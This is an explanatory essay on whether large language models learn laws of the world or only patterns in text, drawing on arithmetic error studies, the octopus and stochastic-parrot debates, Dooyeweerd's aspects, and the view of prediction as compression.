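# Do language models only analyse text, or do they learn laws of the world beyond language?

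## What the question asks

A large language model is a computer program, trained on a very large number of documents, that writes text a piece at a time. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Researchers disagree about what these models learn from the documents. Some think a model learns little more than patterns in the wording. Others think it also learns rules about what the documents describe, such as how bodies move or how people treat one another, and can apply those rules to cases that nobody has written down. The difference matters most for unfamiliar cases, which a model should get right if it has learned the rule but would otherwise get right only by luck.

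A language model is trained on a corpus, a collection of documents that software splits into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model receives the preceding tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next token, a task called next-token prediction. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token slightly more probable in future. The usual penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, so a probability of 50% gives a penalty of 0.69 and a probability of 1% gives a penalty of 4.6. To write text, a program picks a token using the model's probabilities, appends it and runs the model again. The training procedure doesn't specify how the model should arrive at its predictions. After "347 + 258 =", making 605 more probable reduces the penalty by the same amount whether the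 model has stored that sum or worked it out.

### Static analysis of a corpus

A programmer might express the sceptical view by saying that a language model performs static analysis on its corpus. *Astrée* (Kästner, Wilhelm and colleagues, 2010) describes static analysers as tools that inspect a program's code without executing it. The simplest are style checkers, which look for breaches of coding conventions and cannot determine whether the program will run correctly. The paper's namesake, the Astrée analyser, works from the meaning of the code. It can prove that a program will never divide by zero or overflow its memory cells, whatever the input. Engineers have applied it to Airbus flight software.

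One of the paper's small examples sets X to 100,000 and Y to 1,000,000, then repeatedly subtracts 1 from both while X is at least zero. Astrée works out how X and Y relate and proves that X never ends up larger than Y, without running the loop. No general method can answer most of the interesting questions about every possible program, so Astrée analyses a simplified version that includes everything the program can do and some things it can't. As a result, it sometimes reports an error that can't happen, but it never misses an error of the kinds it covers.

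So studying a text can also be a way of learning about its subject. Saying that a language model "only analyses text" doesn't specify whether its analysis is like a style checker's or like Astrée's.

The comparison is imperfect because Astrée's designers built the meaning of the C programming language into it, whereas a language model has to get whatever meaning it uses from the corpus. Documents are also a less complete and reliable guide to the world than code is to a program's run, since writers make mistakes and leave things out. Even code does not always determine what a program will do. Kästner and colleagues show a few lines of C that print different numbers on different machines because the language standard does not define the result, and Astrée makes no prediction in that case.

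### Four hypotheses

In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell asks whether language models retrieve memorised training data, rely on brittle shortcuts, or have something like the "world models" people use to understand and predict events. Separating shortcuts that exploit the wording of documents from those that exploit the subject matter gives four hypotheses about how a model produces an answer.

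| Hypothesis | Familiar cases | Unfamiliar cases | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall: the model reproduces text or a solution from training | Right if the corpus has the answer | Near chance, or the answer to a similar stored case | Follow the documents, including their common mistakes |
| Text regularity: the model follows a pattern in the wording | Right if the usual wording goes with the usual answer | Change with the phrasing even when the facts stay the same | Fluent answers to a question that merely sounds similar |
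| Heuristic: the model uses a rule about the subject with a limited range | Right within the range | Right within the range, wrong outside it | Cluster in a set of cases that one can describe in advance |
| Domain law: the model uses a compact rule that holds throughout | Right | Right | Occasional slips in execution, more of them in longer problems |

Recall includes more than word-for-word copying. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a survey of theory about language models, describes research on "mosaic memory", in which a model patches together passages that partly overlap. Changing a few words in a published problem therefore does not rule out recall.

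A classic example of a regularity in the records comes from image classification. Mitchell describes a network trained to tell malignant skin lesions from benign ones, which was more likely to answer "malignant" when the photograph contained a ruler. In the researchers' collection, photographs with rulers more often showed malignant lesions. The ruler comes from how doctors take pictures, not from the disease.

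A language model can rely on a sentence's grammatical pattern instead of its meaning. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a meaningless string with the same grammatical pattern as "Where is Paris located?". To measure the effect, Shaib and colleagues further trained OLMo 2, a family of openly available models, on sentences in which each kind of fact had its own grammatical pattern. The largest model completed 94% of the facts in their usual pattern, and 93% when antonyms replaced the key words. It completed 40% when the same pairs of names appeared in a pattern that belonged to another kind of fact. With random words in the right pattern it completed only 13%, so the Paris question is an extreme case. Because the researchers planted these associations, the figures are better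 evidence of how far a model can rely on wording than of how often ordinary training has that effect. They did find signs of the same reliance in ready-made models, including GPT-4o.

A domain law is also less than a full world model, which researchers define as an internal account of a domain's states and how they change. Mitchell borrows a scale from Jacob Andreas of MIT that represents the solar system in four ways, from a look-up table of fixed answers to a map, an orrery (a clockwork model with moving planets) and a gravitational simulator. Only the simulator can be used to work out how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun had five percent more mass. A language model might well have a look-up table for one subject and something closer to a simulator for another.

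### A worked example: adding two numbers

Take all the ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 999. There are 1,000 × 1,000 of them, or one million. A system that had learned only the look of arithmetic on the page would follow "347 + 258 =" with a number of about the right length and would almost never be correct. Other systems do better, each in its own way:

- **Stored sums.** A system with 100,000 of the sums in memory gets 10% of randomly drawn pairs right. On the rest it can do little. Its best fixed guess is 999, the most common total, and only one pair in a thousand adds up to that. If it also treats 347 + 258 and 258 + 347 as the same question, and the stored pairs are a random selection, its score rises to about 19% (1 − 0.9²). It has then added a small piece of arithmetic to its memory.
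- **Columns without carrying.** Zaremba and Sutskever point out in *Learning to Execute* (2014) that adding column by column gives a perfect result as long as nothing needs carrying. Of the 100 pairs of single digits, 55 add up to 9 or less. Both the units and the tens must be of this sort (the hundreds can simply stand as they come out), so the method gets 0.55 × 0.55, or 30.25%, of the pairs right. Every wrong answer is too low by 10, 100 or 110.
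- **Size and last digit separately.** Suppose a system works out the last digit exactly, makes a rough estimate of the total, and answers with the nearest number that has the right ending. For 347 + 258 the last digit is 5. An estimate of 602 leads to 605, which is correct, and an estimate of 599 leads to 595. If the estimate is equally likely to miss by any amount up to 10 in either direction, the system is right half the time and otherwise wrong by exactly 10.
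- **Looking one column ahead.** Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, argue that language models, which write a sum from left to right, anticipate each carry from the next column alone. A simple rule of this sort carries only if the digits in that next column reach 10 by themselves. It fails when a column adds up to 9 and a carry arrives from further right, which happens in 90,000 of the million pairs. For 347 + 258 it gives 505. On random pairs it scores 91%.
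- **Carrying.** A system that adds single digits and carries correctly gets all one million.

The estimate of size and last digit has been observed in a real language model. *Modular Arithmetic* (Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2025) cites work on Claude 3.5 Haiku that found one internal pathway for the rough size of an arithmetic result and another for its last digit.

The example shows why a correct answer alone rarely decides between the hypotheses. A system that gives 605 for 347 + 258 may have carried, estimated well, or stored that sum. A score can also mislead, because a system that looks one column ahead has a 15% chance (0.91²⁰) of getting twenty random pairs right, and the score then can't distinguish it from a system that carries. A tester who suspects this shortcut can expose it with the single pair 347 + 258, because the tens add up to 9 and there is a carry from the units.

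A single wrong answer is also weak evidence of how a system adds. A system that never carries would answer 595, but so could one that estimates the total and falls slightly short. Their errors over many problems would distinguish them, because dropped carries always make the total too low, while bad estimates can be too low or too high.

Most tests also don't draw their questions at random. Examiners take them from textbooks and published benchmarks, which are among the documents that end up in a training corpus. Researchers call this contamination, and Gan and colleagues note that evaluators must therefore separate reasoning from the recall of benchmark material.

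### What errors in real models look like

Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, applied this way of thinking to leading models of 2025. They set 100 sums of two random numbers at every length from 1 to 100 digits and allowed the models to give only the answer. Accuracy fell as the numbers grew. Memorised sums cannot explain the correct answers on long numbers, because any corpus contains only a tiny fraction of the possible 40-digit additions. In most errors, the model had either shifted one number by a few places or mishandled a borderline carry, where a column adds up to 9 or 10. These two mistakes accounted for 87.9% of the errors of Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

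GPT-5 was also more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three. Its software splits long numbers into groups of three digits, and Bie and colleagues suspect that one or two digits left over at the end cause trouble. These leftover digits are a feature of the text and have no counterpart in arithmetic.

The borderline carries are harder to classify. Several models made mistakes roughly as if each borderline carry had a small, independent chance p of going wrong, so a sum with n of them would be correct with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With fifteen borderline carries, a 1% chance of error per carry leaves 86% of sums correct, and a 5% chance leaves 46%. Bie and colleagues conclude that the models have not found a reliable way to add. One could also describe the models as having roughly the right rule but executing it badly.

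In practice, the difference between a heuristic and a noisy law may be a matter of degree. *The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives a possible example from Qwen3-4B, a small model, adding three ten-digit numbers. It presents evidence that the model keeps a continuous estimate of what the columns to the right contribute. If the true contribution is 1.51, the carry is 1, and a small error in the estimate doesn't change it. If the true contribution is 0.98, a small error can turn a carry of 0 into a carry of 1. On this account, the model tracks the correct quantity for addition but still fails in a predictable set of cases, as a heuristic would.

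Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, conclude that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised sums. They examined the inner workings of several models, chiefly Llama 3 8B, on problems with numbers up to 1,000, and found many small rules that each slightly influence the answer. In 226 − 68, for instance, one unit of the network makes results between 150 and 180 more likely. They add that models which read numbers one digit at a time might work differently. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues found separate groups of units for separate digit positions, and see a more structured process. De Leeuw and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Deception*, cite some earlier results suggesting that models generalise in addition and others suggesting that they look sums up.

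### One model, several methods

The answer can vary by subject within one model, because training favours whatever lowers the penalty on each subject. A famous poem appears in thousands of copies, so storing it lowers the penalty. If a sentence pattern nearly always introduces a country, the country is a good prediction whether or not the rest of the sentence makes sense. Sums are too numerous to store, but a few rough rules get many of them right. In some domains an exact rule may take less space to store than the exceptions to a rough one, and the model could then learn a law. The same model can do all four, and GPT-5's results suggest that the text and the arithmetic can both have effects within a single task.

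The leading systems of 2026 also learn from more than text. Developers train them on images and tool use, and reward them for correct results. These rewards give a model information that no document supplied. For example, a model that attempts a thousand sums and gets a mark for each one receives a thousand facts about addition. Tools also make it harder to tell what a model has learned. In the tests by Bie and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro made far fewer mistakes when it could run code, mostly because it wrote short Python scripts and copied out the result.

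So when a current system solves an unfamiliar problem, its success no longer shows what a model can learn from text alone. Models with simpler training are better evidence. Nikankin and colleagues chose models without extra training in arithmetic to see what ordinary language-model training produces. In *Arithmetic with Language Models*, Maltoni and Ferrara (2023) trained a small model only to predict the next token in binary sums and products. It gave correct answers to problems outside its training data.

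## What text can carry: the main positions

Researchers disagree widely about whether documents contain enough information for a learner to work out how the things they describe behave. In a 2022 survey cited in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about half of the researchers in natural language processing agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense. Some of the disagreement is about the word "understand", and the rest is about what a model could do, which experiments can help to settle.

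### The octopus on the cable

The best-known argument that text alone is not enough to learn meaning comes from Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*. They call the observable part of language "form", which includes marks on a page, bytes in a file and movements of the mouth. They define meaning as a relation M, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that a speaker can use e to convey. Intents concern things outside language, such as a window that the speaker wants open. Understanding e means recovering i. Because a corpus contains expressions but no intents, Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on form cannot learn M.

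They illustrate this with two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. Small talk goes well. Later, A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks how B got on with it. The octopus has no idea what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so it sends "Cool idea, great job!", which B often wrote in reply to similar messages. A might accept that. Finally, a bear chases A, who has only a couple of sticks and asks how to turn them into a weapon, and the octopus has nothing useful to send.

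Bender and Koller say that more listening would not help. People constantly have new things to say, so an octopus without meaning would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. This is a weak step in the argument. Someone who knows how to carry can answer infinitely many sums without memorising any of them, and the octopus needs an infinite memory only if it cannot find rules. (Whether prediction rewards a learner for finding rules is the subject of a separate argument, about compression.)

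Bender and Koller's second thought experiment is easier to examine because it involves no guessing at intentions. Suppose someone trains a language model on all the well-formed Java code on the website GitHub, without a compiler or any examples of what the programs do, and then asks it what a program would output. They say the model could not answer, because the code does not include information on how to run it. Colleagues pointed out that the code includes unit tests, short checks that specify the output expected from a given input. Bender and Koller accept that a learner could conceivably get the meaning of Java from these tests, but only if its developers equipped it to identify and interpret them. They say it would then have partial grounding, meaning some connection to things outside the text.

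This concession applies to many ordinary documents, because they contain similar pairs. A textbook prints a sum next to its total, and a laboratory report describes a set-up and then what happened. It is not obvious that a model needs a special mechanism to use these pairs, since next-token prediction penalises a wrong guess about the expected output in a unit test just as it penalises any other wrong guess. If such pairs count as grounding, a real corpus contains more than form, and the octopus, which has mostly overheard chat about daily life, is a poor stand-in for a model trained on the internet.

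Bender and Koller also gave the prompt "Three plus five equals" to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and sampled five continuations. Four gave wrong answers (seven, six, ten and five), and one gave no number. Bender and Koller wrote that the problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM". This prediction turned out to be wrong. According to *To Dissect an Octopus*, a blog post about the debate, the blogger Gwern Branwen tried their prompts on GPT-3, the next model in the series, and it got the arithmetic questions right. GPT-3 could have recalled such small sums, but Maltoni and Ferrara's network, which learned only by predicting tokens, solved binary sums that were not in its training data.

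The broader thesis is harder to refute. *To Dissect an Octopus* describes the octopus as an illustration of what B has and the octopus lacks, not as a test to be passed. The claim is only that some test would eventually expose a system that learns only form, so passing any one test does not disprove it. Bender and Koller reason similarly about machine translation. They say that accurate translation by models trained on separate texts in each language would seem to contradict their conclusion, but that one could instead infer that translation does not require understanding. A defender who always answers this way cannot be refuted, but is no longer predicting what models will be able to do.

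A model that continues a text with a common but false phrase could still have the right fact, because it is predicting what people would write, which is often not the truth. As the post points out, writers seldom mention the obvious, and one is more likely to read "pigs fly" than "pigs walk".

### Stochastic parrots

Bender, Gebru and colleagues made a stronger claim in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). They describe a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, based on how likely the forms are to combine, not what they mean. The word "stochastic" refers to this reliance on probability. On their account, the system has no model of the world. In terms of the four hypotheses, everything it does would be recall or text regularity.

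Bender, Gebru and colleagues argue that a language model's output makes sense because readers supply the meaning. People interpret words by imagining what the writer believes and intends, and they do this even when there is no writer. This habit is risky when the words are fluent but wrong. They cite the case of a Palestinian man whose Facebook post said "good morning" in Arabic. Translation software turned it into "attack them" in Hebrew, and Israeli police arrested him.

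Some evidence from the period fits the parrot account. Bender and Koller describe two studies of BERT, a language model from 2018. BERT did surprisingly well on a test of argument comprehension, but fell to chance when researchers added negated versions of the questions so that certain words no longer gave away the answer. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, it did well by relying on how much the two sentences overlapped, and scored significantly below chance on examples designed to defeat that shortcut. These studies are good evidence that one model relied on regularities in text on two tests, but they don't establish that every model trained on text must work this way.

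Bender, Gebru and colleagues argue that a language model's output cannot be grounded in a model of the world or of the reader, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. But a learner can develop something that does not appear in its data. An internal record of who is in which room would help a model predict the next sentence of a detective story, and training could produce such a record for that reason alone. Their "stochastic parrot" account would be false of any model in which researchers found such a record and showed that altering it changed the model's answers.

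### Meaning from the relations among words

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the assumption that a word gets its meaning from the things it refers to. Their example is the postage stamp. Stamps could be made of clear glass, be larger than a house, or exist only online, and intelligent ants might use pheromones as stamps. People know what the term means without having considered all these possibilities. Very roughly, a stamp is something you pay for and attach to a letter to have it delivered. The concept gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts, such as payment, letter and delivery, which philosophers call its conceptual role. When credit cards appeared, everyone knew at once that they could buy stamps with them.

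The equation f = ma similarly states how force, mass and acceleration are related without defining any of them. Most people can use it without being able to say what mass ultimately is. Someone who learned the equation from a book would have learned a domain law.

A learner might be able to recover these relations from text. Piantadosi and Hill reason that human concepts produced the text, so it carries clues to them, much as the moon's movements carry clues to gravity. They also cite a mathematical result on reconstructing a system from a partial record. For example, a pendulum's state consists of its position and velocity. One measurement of position doesn't show which way the pendulum is swinging, but two in quick succession do, so a record of positions is enough to work out its velocity as well. Text is a far messier record, and writers choose what to leave out, so Piantadosi and Hill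 conclude only that intuition is a poor guide to what a learner can deduce from text.

Their best examples involve something missing from the training data. AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins, was trained without zinc ions, but it often places the parts of a protein correctly around the spot where one belongs. Closer to language, they cite a model trained only on text that recovered much of the geometry of colour, meaning which colours are close to which. In other work they cite, models needed only a few examples to match this geometry to real colours.

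A simplified case shows why a few examples can be enough to match words to colours. In it, twelve colours are spaced evenly around a wheel, and a learner knows how similar every pair of colour words is but has never seen a colour. Rotating or flipping the words around the wheel preserves all the similarities, so 24 ways of matching words to colours fit what the learner knows. Showing it which colour is "red" leaves two, which are mirror images of each other. A second example leaves one, unless it is the colour directly opposite red. So text could supply nearly all of the structure, and the learner still couldn't tell which colour is red.

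Critics can reply that this last step is the crucial one. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) argues that even if a word's meaning lies in the inferences it supports, some of those inferences must connect to perception and action, as when someone points at an animal and says "this is a cat". Piantadosi and Hill concede that their octopus lacks some of the role of "coconut", including what a coconut looks like, but they treat reference as one optional part of a word's role. They compare the octopus to people who don't know that water is H₂O but still know a good deal about water.

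If models use conceptual roles, changing one relation in a question should change the answers that depend on it. The view that they do could fail this test. The largest model that Shaib and colleagues trained gives a reason for caution, because its answers hardly changed when antonyms replaced the key words.

A system might also learn laws about things without being able to refer to them. The octopus might learn from enough messages that coconuts fall when dropped and float in water, and use this to advise A, without being able to pick out a coconut on a beach. So a model could learn domain laws from text even if Bender and Koller are right about reference. The relations it learns could also be shallow, which is compatible with Piantadosi and Hill being right about meaning. Ladyman and Nefdt, in *Are AI language models scientific models of language?*, point out that scientific models often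 predict well and capture some lawlike structure without representing causes or mechanisms. They apply this to language models as models of language, but the same caution is useful for models of anything else.

### Libraries and new names

A middle view holds that the knowledge is real but belongs to the people who wrote the documents. Farrell, Gopnik, Shalizi and Evans (2025) describe large models as cultural technologies, which transmit what people have written. On this view, a language model understands mechanics no more than a library does, even if the library contains everything Newton published and readers can learn mechanics there.

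Language models write sentences that no library contains, but this is less of a problem for the view than it seems, because a new sentence can take its meaning from old words. *Agentic Large Language Models* summarises Mandelkern and Linzen's argument that people can refer to the mathematician Peano without having met him, because they belong to a community that has long used his name. A model trained on that community's writing may be able to refer to him in much the same way.

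Lederman and Mahowald find that newly coined names pose a difficulty for the library comparison. Suppose a model working on a proof defines a kind of set that no one has described, calls it a "brindle set", and uses the name correctly for three pages. No writer in the corpus used the name for this, so the model can't have inherited its reference from earlier use. A defender of the comparison can say that the new name gets its reference from the old words in its definition, or that it starts to refer when a human reader takes it up. These replies seem to me less convincing when the model names a particular thing that only it has dealt with, such as a file it has just created.

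To address the question of laws, the middle view needs to specify what "transmit" includes. Ned Block imagined a machine, nicknamed Blockhead, that answers every question by looking up a reply that a huge team prepared in advance. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) suggest treating Blockhead as the null hypothesis about language models and looking for evidence against it. They argue that models are more than Blockheads because they can blend patterns from their training data into new text. But a slide rule is a cultural technology too, and it gives answers that nobody has ever written down. If transmission includes passing on working procedures, the middle view is compatible with a model that has learned domain laws. If it means passing on only what documents state, then correct answers that depend on a rule absent from the corpus would count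 against the middle view.

### Learning about people without growing up among them

The sociologist Harry Collins argues that learning from the internet is not socialisation. A child learns how to behave by living among people who respond to what it does, whereas a model in training receives a record of what people said to one another.

Research on how children learn language gives this some support. Bender and Koller cite a report that Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German. In an experiment, infants in English-speaking families learned to distinguish the sounds of Mandarin from short sessions with a live speaker, but not from Mandarin television or radio. Toddlers learned a word from someone who was attending to the same object as they were, but not from someone speaking behind a screen. However, a language model trains on trillions of words, far more than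 any child hears, so a method that fails for an infant in a few sessions might still work for a model.

Pock, Ye and Moore (2023), in *LLMs grasp morality in concept*, take nearly the opposite view to Collins. They describe a child learning "fairness" by connecting it to other things, such as norms, effort and deserved reward. Society's writing contains these connections and the disputes about them, so they argue that a model trained on it already grasps fairness as a concept before its developers try to teach it any values. They add that this holds only if the model represents the society faithfully. This is hard to achieve, because people seldom write down what everyone around them takes for granted, and some groups write much more than others.

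Collins could be right about what it takes to care about unfairness or have to answer for it, even if models are good at knowing what people would call unfair. Predicting social life requires only that knowledge. His argument would be much weaker as a claim about prediction if models did as well as insiders in unfamiliar social situations governed by unwritten norms, which experiments on social prediction can partly test.

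### Dooyeweerd's aspects

Text may carry some kinds of knowledge about the world better than others. One way to divide these kinds comes from the Dutch philosopher Herman Dooyeweerd (d. 1977), who distinguished fifteen aspects of reality, each with its own laws. In order, they concern number, space, motion, physical things, life, sensation, analysis, formation, language, social life, economy, beauty, justice, love and faith. The aspects concerning formation, language and social life are called formative, lingual and social below.

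- **Formative.** This aspect covers planning, shaping and making. Someone organising a wedding functions in it by booking the hall before sending out invitations that give its address.
- **Lingual.** Here the concern is to represent meaning in symbols. The invitation must make clear who is getting married, where and when.
- **Social.** People relate to each other in roles, as hosts, guests and relatives. An invitation that lists the groom's mother among the catering staff offends her.

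Someone can succeed in one of these aspects and fail in another. A wedding invitation may be clear but arrive after the wedding because of bad planning, or be clear and punctual but insulting. This illustrates Dooyeweerd's claim that the aspects are irreducible, meaning that no aspect's laws can replace or explain another's. *Dooyeweerd's Theory of Aspects*, a page on dooy.info, a website about his philosophy, compares the aspects to the north and east sides of a building, because no one can work out what one side looks like from the other.

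The aspects are also ordered by dependence. Full social life needs symbols to communicate with, and using symbols needs the ability to put things into a structure. The laws of the early aspects, which are number, space, motion and physics, leave no choice, so a dropped plate falls. From roughly the analytical aspect onwards, the laws are norms, which people can break, though with consequences. A domain law is therefore easier to imagine for the early aspects, since knowing every norm of politeness would still not tell you what a particular guest will say.

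### What a language model has to encapsulate

Andrew Basden, who runs dooy.info and built AI systems for industry in the 1980s, applies these ideas to language models in *On Representing Knowledge in an AI System* (2025). He regards a computer program as the set of laws for a small virtual world. A chess program must contain laws of space for the board, very limited laws of motion for the moves, and laws of planning for strategy, but it needs little physics or biology.

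A language model is different because the purpose of the lingual aspect is to signify meanings from any aspect. "Seven" signifies an amount, "friend" something social and "goodness" something ethical. Basden argues that a language model must therefore contain some knowledge of every aspect to respond meaningfully to whatever people ask. He adds that grammar and the things speakers do with language, such as joking or presupposing, draw on further aspects. According to the dooy.info page that describes the aspects, Dooyeweerd himself seems to have assumed that each aspect is connected to the others in this way.

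The argument gives a good reason to expect that training on language, unlike training on chess, will touch on every domain people write about. It doesn't establish what kind of knowledge results. A system can use "seven" in fluent sentences without being able to add, and mere associations between words could count as "some knowledge". Basden himself wrote in *Artificial Intelligence Thought Experiment* (2023) that a chatbot's knowledge of which words typically follow which is knowledge of syntax, and that it picks up only some knowledge of what words signify. So the argument is compatible with all four hypotheses, and a different one may hold for each aspect. Its weakest form would fail only if, in some aspect that people write about at length, a model did no better than it could by knowing the usual wording.

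### Are earlier aspects more reliable?

Basden predicts that AI will be more reliable in applications where the earlier aspects, such as number, space and motion, matter most than in those where the later ones, such as language and social life, do. His example in *An Integrated Understanding of AI* is X-ray analysis, which is mainly spatial and, he says, more reliable than ChatGPT.

One of his reasons is that each aspect's laws incorporate the laws of all the earlier ones, so complexity grows faster than the Fibonacci series. If each aspect adds one unit of its own laws, the totals run 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, reaching 256 for the lingual aspect and 16,384 for the last. But this counts the same laws repeatedly, since the laws of number enter once directly, again through space, and again through motion. A system that stores each set once needs nine sets for language and fifteen for everything,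 a much smaller increase.

His other reason is that earlier laws are more determinate. Three plus four is always seven, while a question may have several good answers. This makes the laws of later aspects harder to state, but it may make many of their tasks easier, since hundreds of replies to a friendly greeting are acceptable.

Evidence from within language models doesn't follow the order neatly. The leading models that Bie and colleagues tested wrote fluent prose but were unreliable at adding long numbers unaided, even though number is the first aspect. Basden could reply that he is comparing applications, and that arithmetic is a job for a calculator, which adds perfectly, rather than a chatbot. But applications differ in their training data, design and scoring as well as in their main aspect. Training data alone can reverse the order. Motion is the central aspect of driving, yet Basden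 mentions a driverless car that killed a cyclist who was pushing a bicycle, and he blames training that had covered only cyclists who were riding.

A fairer test would compare one model's answers to questions about number, motion, planning and social life. The questions should be about equally common in the corpus, take a similar number of steps, and get similar agreement from human experts. If the model were just as reliable on the social questions as on the others, the prediction would be wrong. Studies of planning and of social prediction supply parts of this comparison, though researchers did not design them for it.

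### The 12,288 numbers

Basden's technical account of ChatGPT also needs correcting. He writes that ChatGPT stores its words in a table with 12,288 columns, and that each column is a "parameter" recording how far some property applies to a word. "Cat", for example, would score highly in columns for pet, mammal and noun, if those columns existed. He says he could not find out how the parameters were chosen, and supposes that people picked a starting set and software then extended it. In his 2023 piece, he wrote that ChatGPT has millions of parameters and that its designers select them manually. *An Integrated Understanding of AI* suggests that each of the "more than 12,000" parameters may represent a different permutation of the fifteen aspects.

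The figure is in fact the length of the internal vectors in GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT. GPT-3 turns each token into a vector, which is a list of 12,288 numbers. Its designers chose the length of the list but not what any position in it stands for, because training sets the values, along with the rest of the network, to improve prediction. "Parameter" normally means one of the values adjusted in training, and a large language model has billions of them.

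Millière and Buckner describe how earlier networks learned word vectors, which are lists of numbers, by predicting a word's context from the word, or the word from its context. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen", although nobody had set aside a number for royalty or sex. Such a distinction can also be spread over many numbers in the list, so there is no reason to expect each number to represent one aspect of meaning, or one combination of aspects.

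The correction undermines Basden's explanation that ChatGPT makes some of its errors because 12,288 parameters may not cover all the laws of all the aspects. It also removes the basis for his recommendation that developers interview experts, using the aspects as a checklist, to find missing parameters. That could work for a system whose designers name its variables, but a language model has no list of named variables to complete.

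He also complains that ChatGPT reduces language to quantities, which fits poorly with his own account of computers. He explains in the 2023 piece that the pattern 01100001 can stand for the number 97 or the letter "a", depending on the convention in use. If a pattern of bits can stand for a letter, storing something as numbers does not by itself make it a quantity.

His main argument still stands, because it depends on what people use language to talk about and not on the layout of a vector. His prediction about earlier and later aspects also stands, with the weaknesses already described, as does his point about the choice of documents, which developers do control. He says that most of ChatGPT's training text came from affluent, educated people in the Global North, and that it plays down religious faith as a result. If he is right, the model will have less text from which to learn about faith,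 however wide its vectors are. Developers can find out how much it has learned only by testing it.

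## When prediction rewards learning a rule

Predicting a text well amounts to compressing it, and a rule can be far shorter than a list of its consequences. This is the main theoretical reason to expect that next-token prediction could lead a model to learn the laws of a domain. The argument shows only that a law is sometimes the most compact solution. Some of the clearest evidence on whether training finds such solutions comes from small networks that learn arithmetic.

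### Prediction as compression

With a logarithm to base 2 instead of the natural logarithm, the penalty for a token comes out in bits, so a probability of 50% costs 1 bit. For a text of n tokens, x₁ to xₙ, the total is

L = −Σ log₂ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

where p is the probability the model gave each token after the tokens before it. Dividing L by n gives the average cost per token, or cross-entropy loss.

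A technique called arithmetic coding can turn the text into a file of almost exactly L bits. It begins with the interval from 0 to 1 and gives each possible first token a share proportional to its probability. It keeps the share of the token that actually occurs, divides that share among the possible second tokens in the same way, and continues until the text ends. The file records a number from the last interval. If a text has two tokens, with probabilities of 1/2 and 1/4, the last interval has a width of 1/8, which takes about three binary digits to identify. The penalties also add up to 1 + 2 = 3 bits. Delétang and colleagues conclude in *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) that the standard way of training language models already aims for maximum compression.

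Anyone who wants to unpack the file needs the same model, though. According to *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (2025), models such as Chinchilla 70B compress data much better than the ordinary programs gzip and LZMA2. But Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters fill 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each. A complete count therefore has two parts:

total description length = bits for the model + bits for the data given the model.

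A model that contained the whole corpus would reduce the second part to zero, but the first part would then be as long as the corpus.

### When a rule costs less than a list

In the earlier example of adding two numbers from 0 to 999, there are 1,999 possible totals, so specifying one takes log₂ 1,999, or about 11 bits. Suppose that a rule for adding with carrying takes 1,000 bits. (This figure is invented, and the real one would depend on how the network represents the rule.) Storing 90 sums takes 990 bits, less than the rule. Storing 91 takes 1,001 bits, and from there on the rule takes fewer bits. Storing all one million sums would take 11 million bits, while the rule would still take 1,000.

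In between, a heuristic can require the fewest bits in total. Looking one column ahead gives the right total for 91% of random pairs. Suppose this method takes 700 bits. A model that uses it can give its answer a probability of 91% and share the other 9% among the totals that would be right if it had missed a carry. Its predictions then add about 0.55 bits per sum on average. The table gives the total number of bits.

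| Different sums in the corpus | Storing each sum | Looking one column ahead | Carrying correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 550 | 728 | 1,000 |
| 200 | 2,200 | 810 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 11,000 | 1,250 | 1,000 |

On these figures, storage is cheapest up to about 67 sums, the heuristic from there to about 550, and the full rule after that.

Only different sums count towards these thresholds. If "2 + 2 = 4" appears in ten thousand documents, one stored copy covers them all.

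A model may therefore rely on recall in rare domains even if it has learned laws in common ones. A corpus might contain only thirty examples of how a small port calculates its harbour fees. Storing them at 11 bits each takes 330 bits, much less than a 1,000-bit rule. The rule needs fewer bits if it can reuse something the model already has. If the fee is a ship's length times a rate, and the model can already multiply, the rest of the rule might take 100 bits, less than the 110 needed to store ten examples. Gan and colleagues describe a theorem that supports this idea. It limits how much worse a model can do on new examples than on its training examples. The limit depends on how many bits it takes to encode the solutions to all the tasks together, and tasks with a shared structure need fewer bits.

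### Where the argument falls short

Ordinary training reduces only the bits needed to encode the data, not those needed to describe the model. Developers choose the number of parameters in advance, so a model with spare room can store a list without adding to the loss. No program can find the shortest description of every text. Training makes many small changes that each lower the loss, so it may never reach a short rule that helps only when all its parts are in place.

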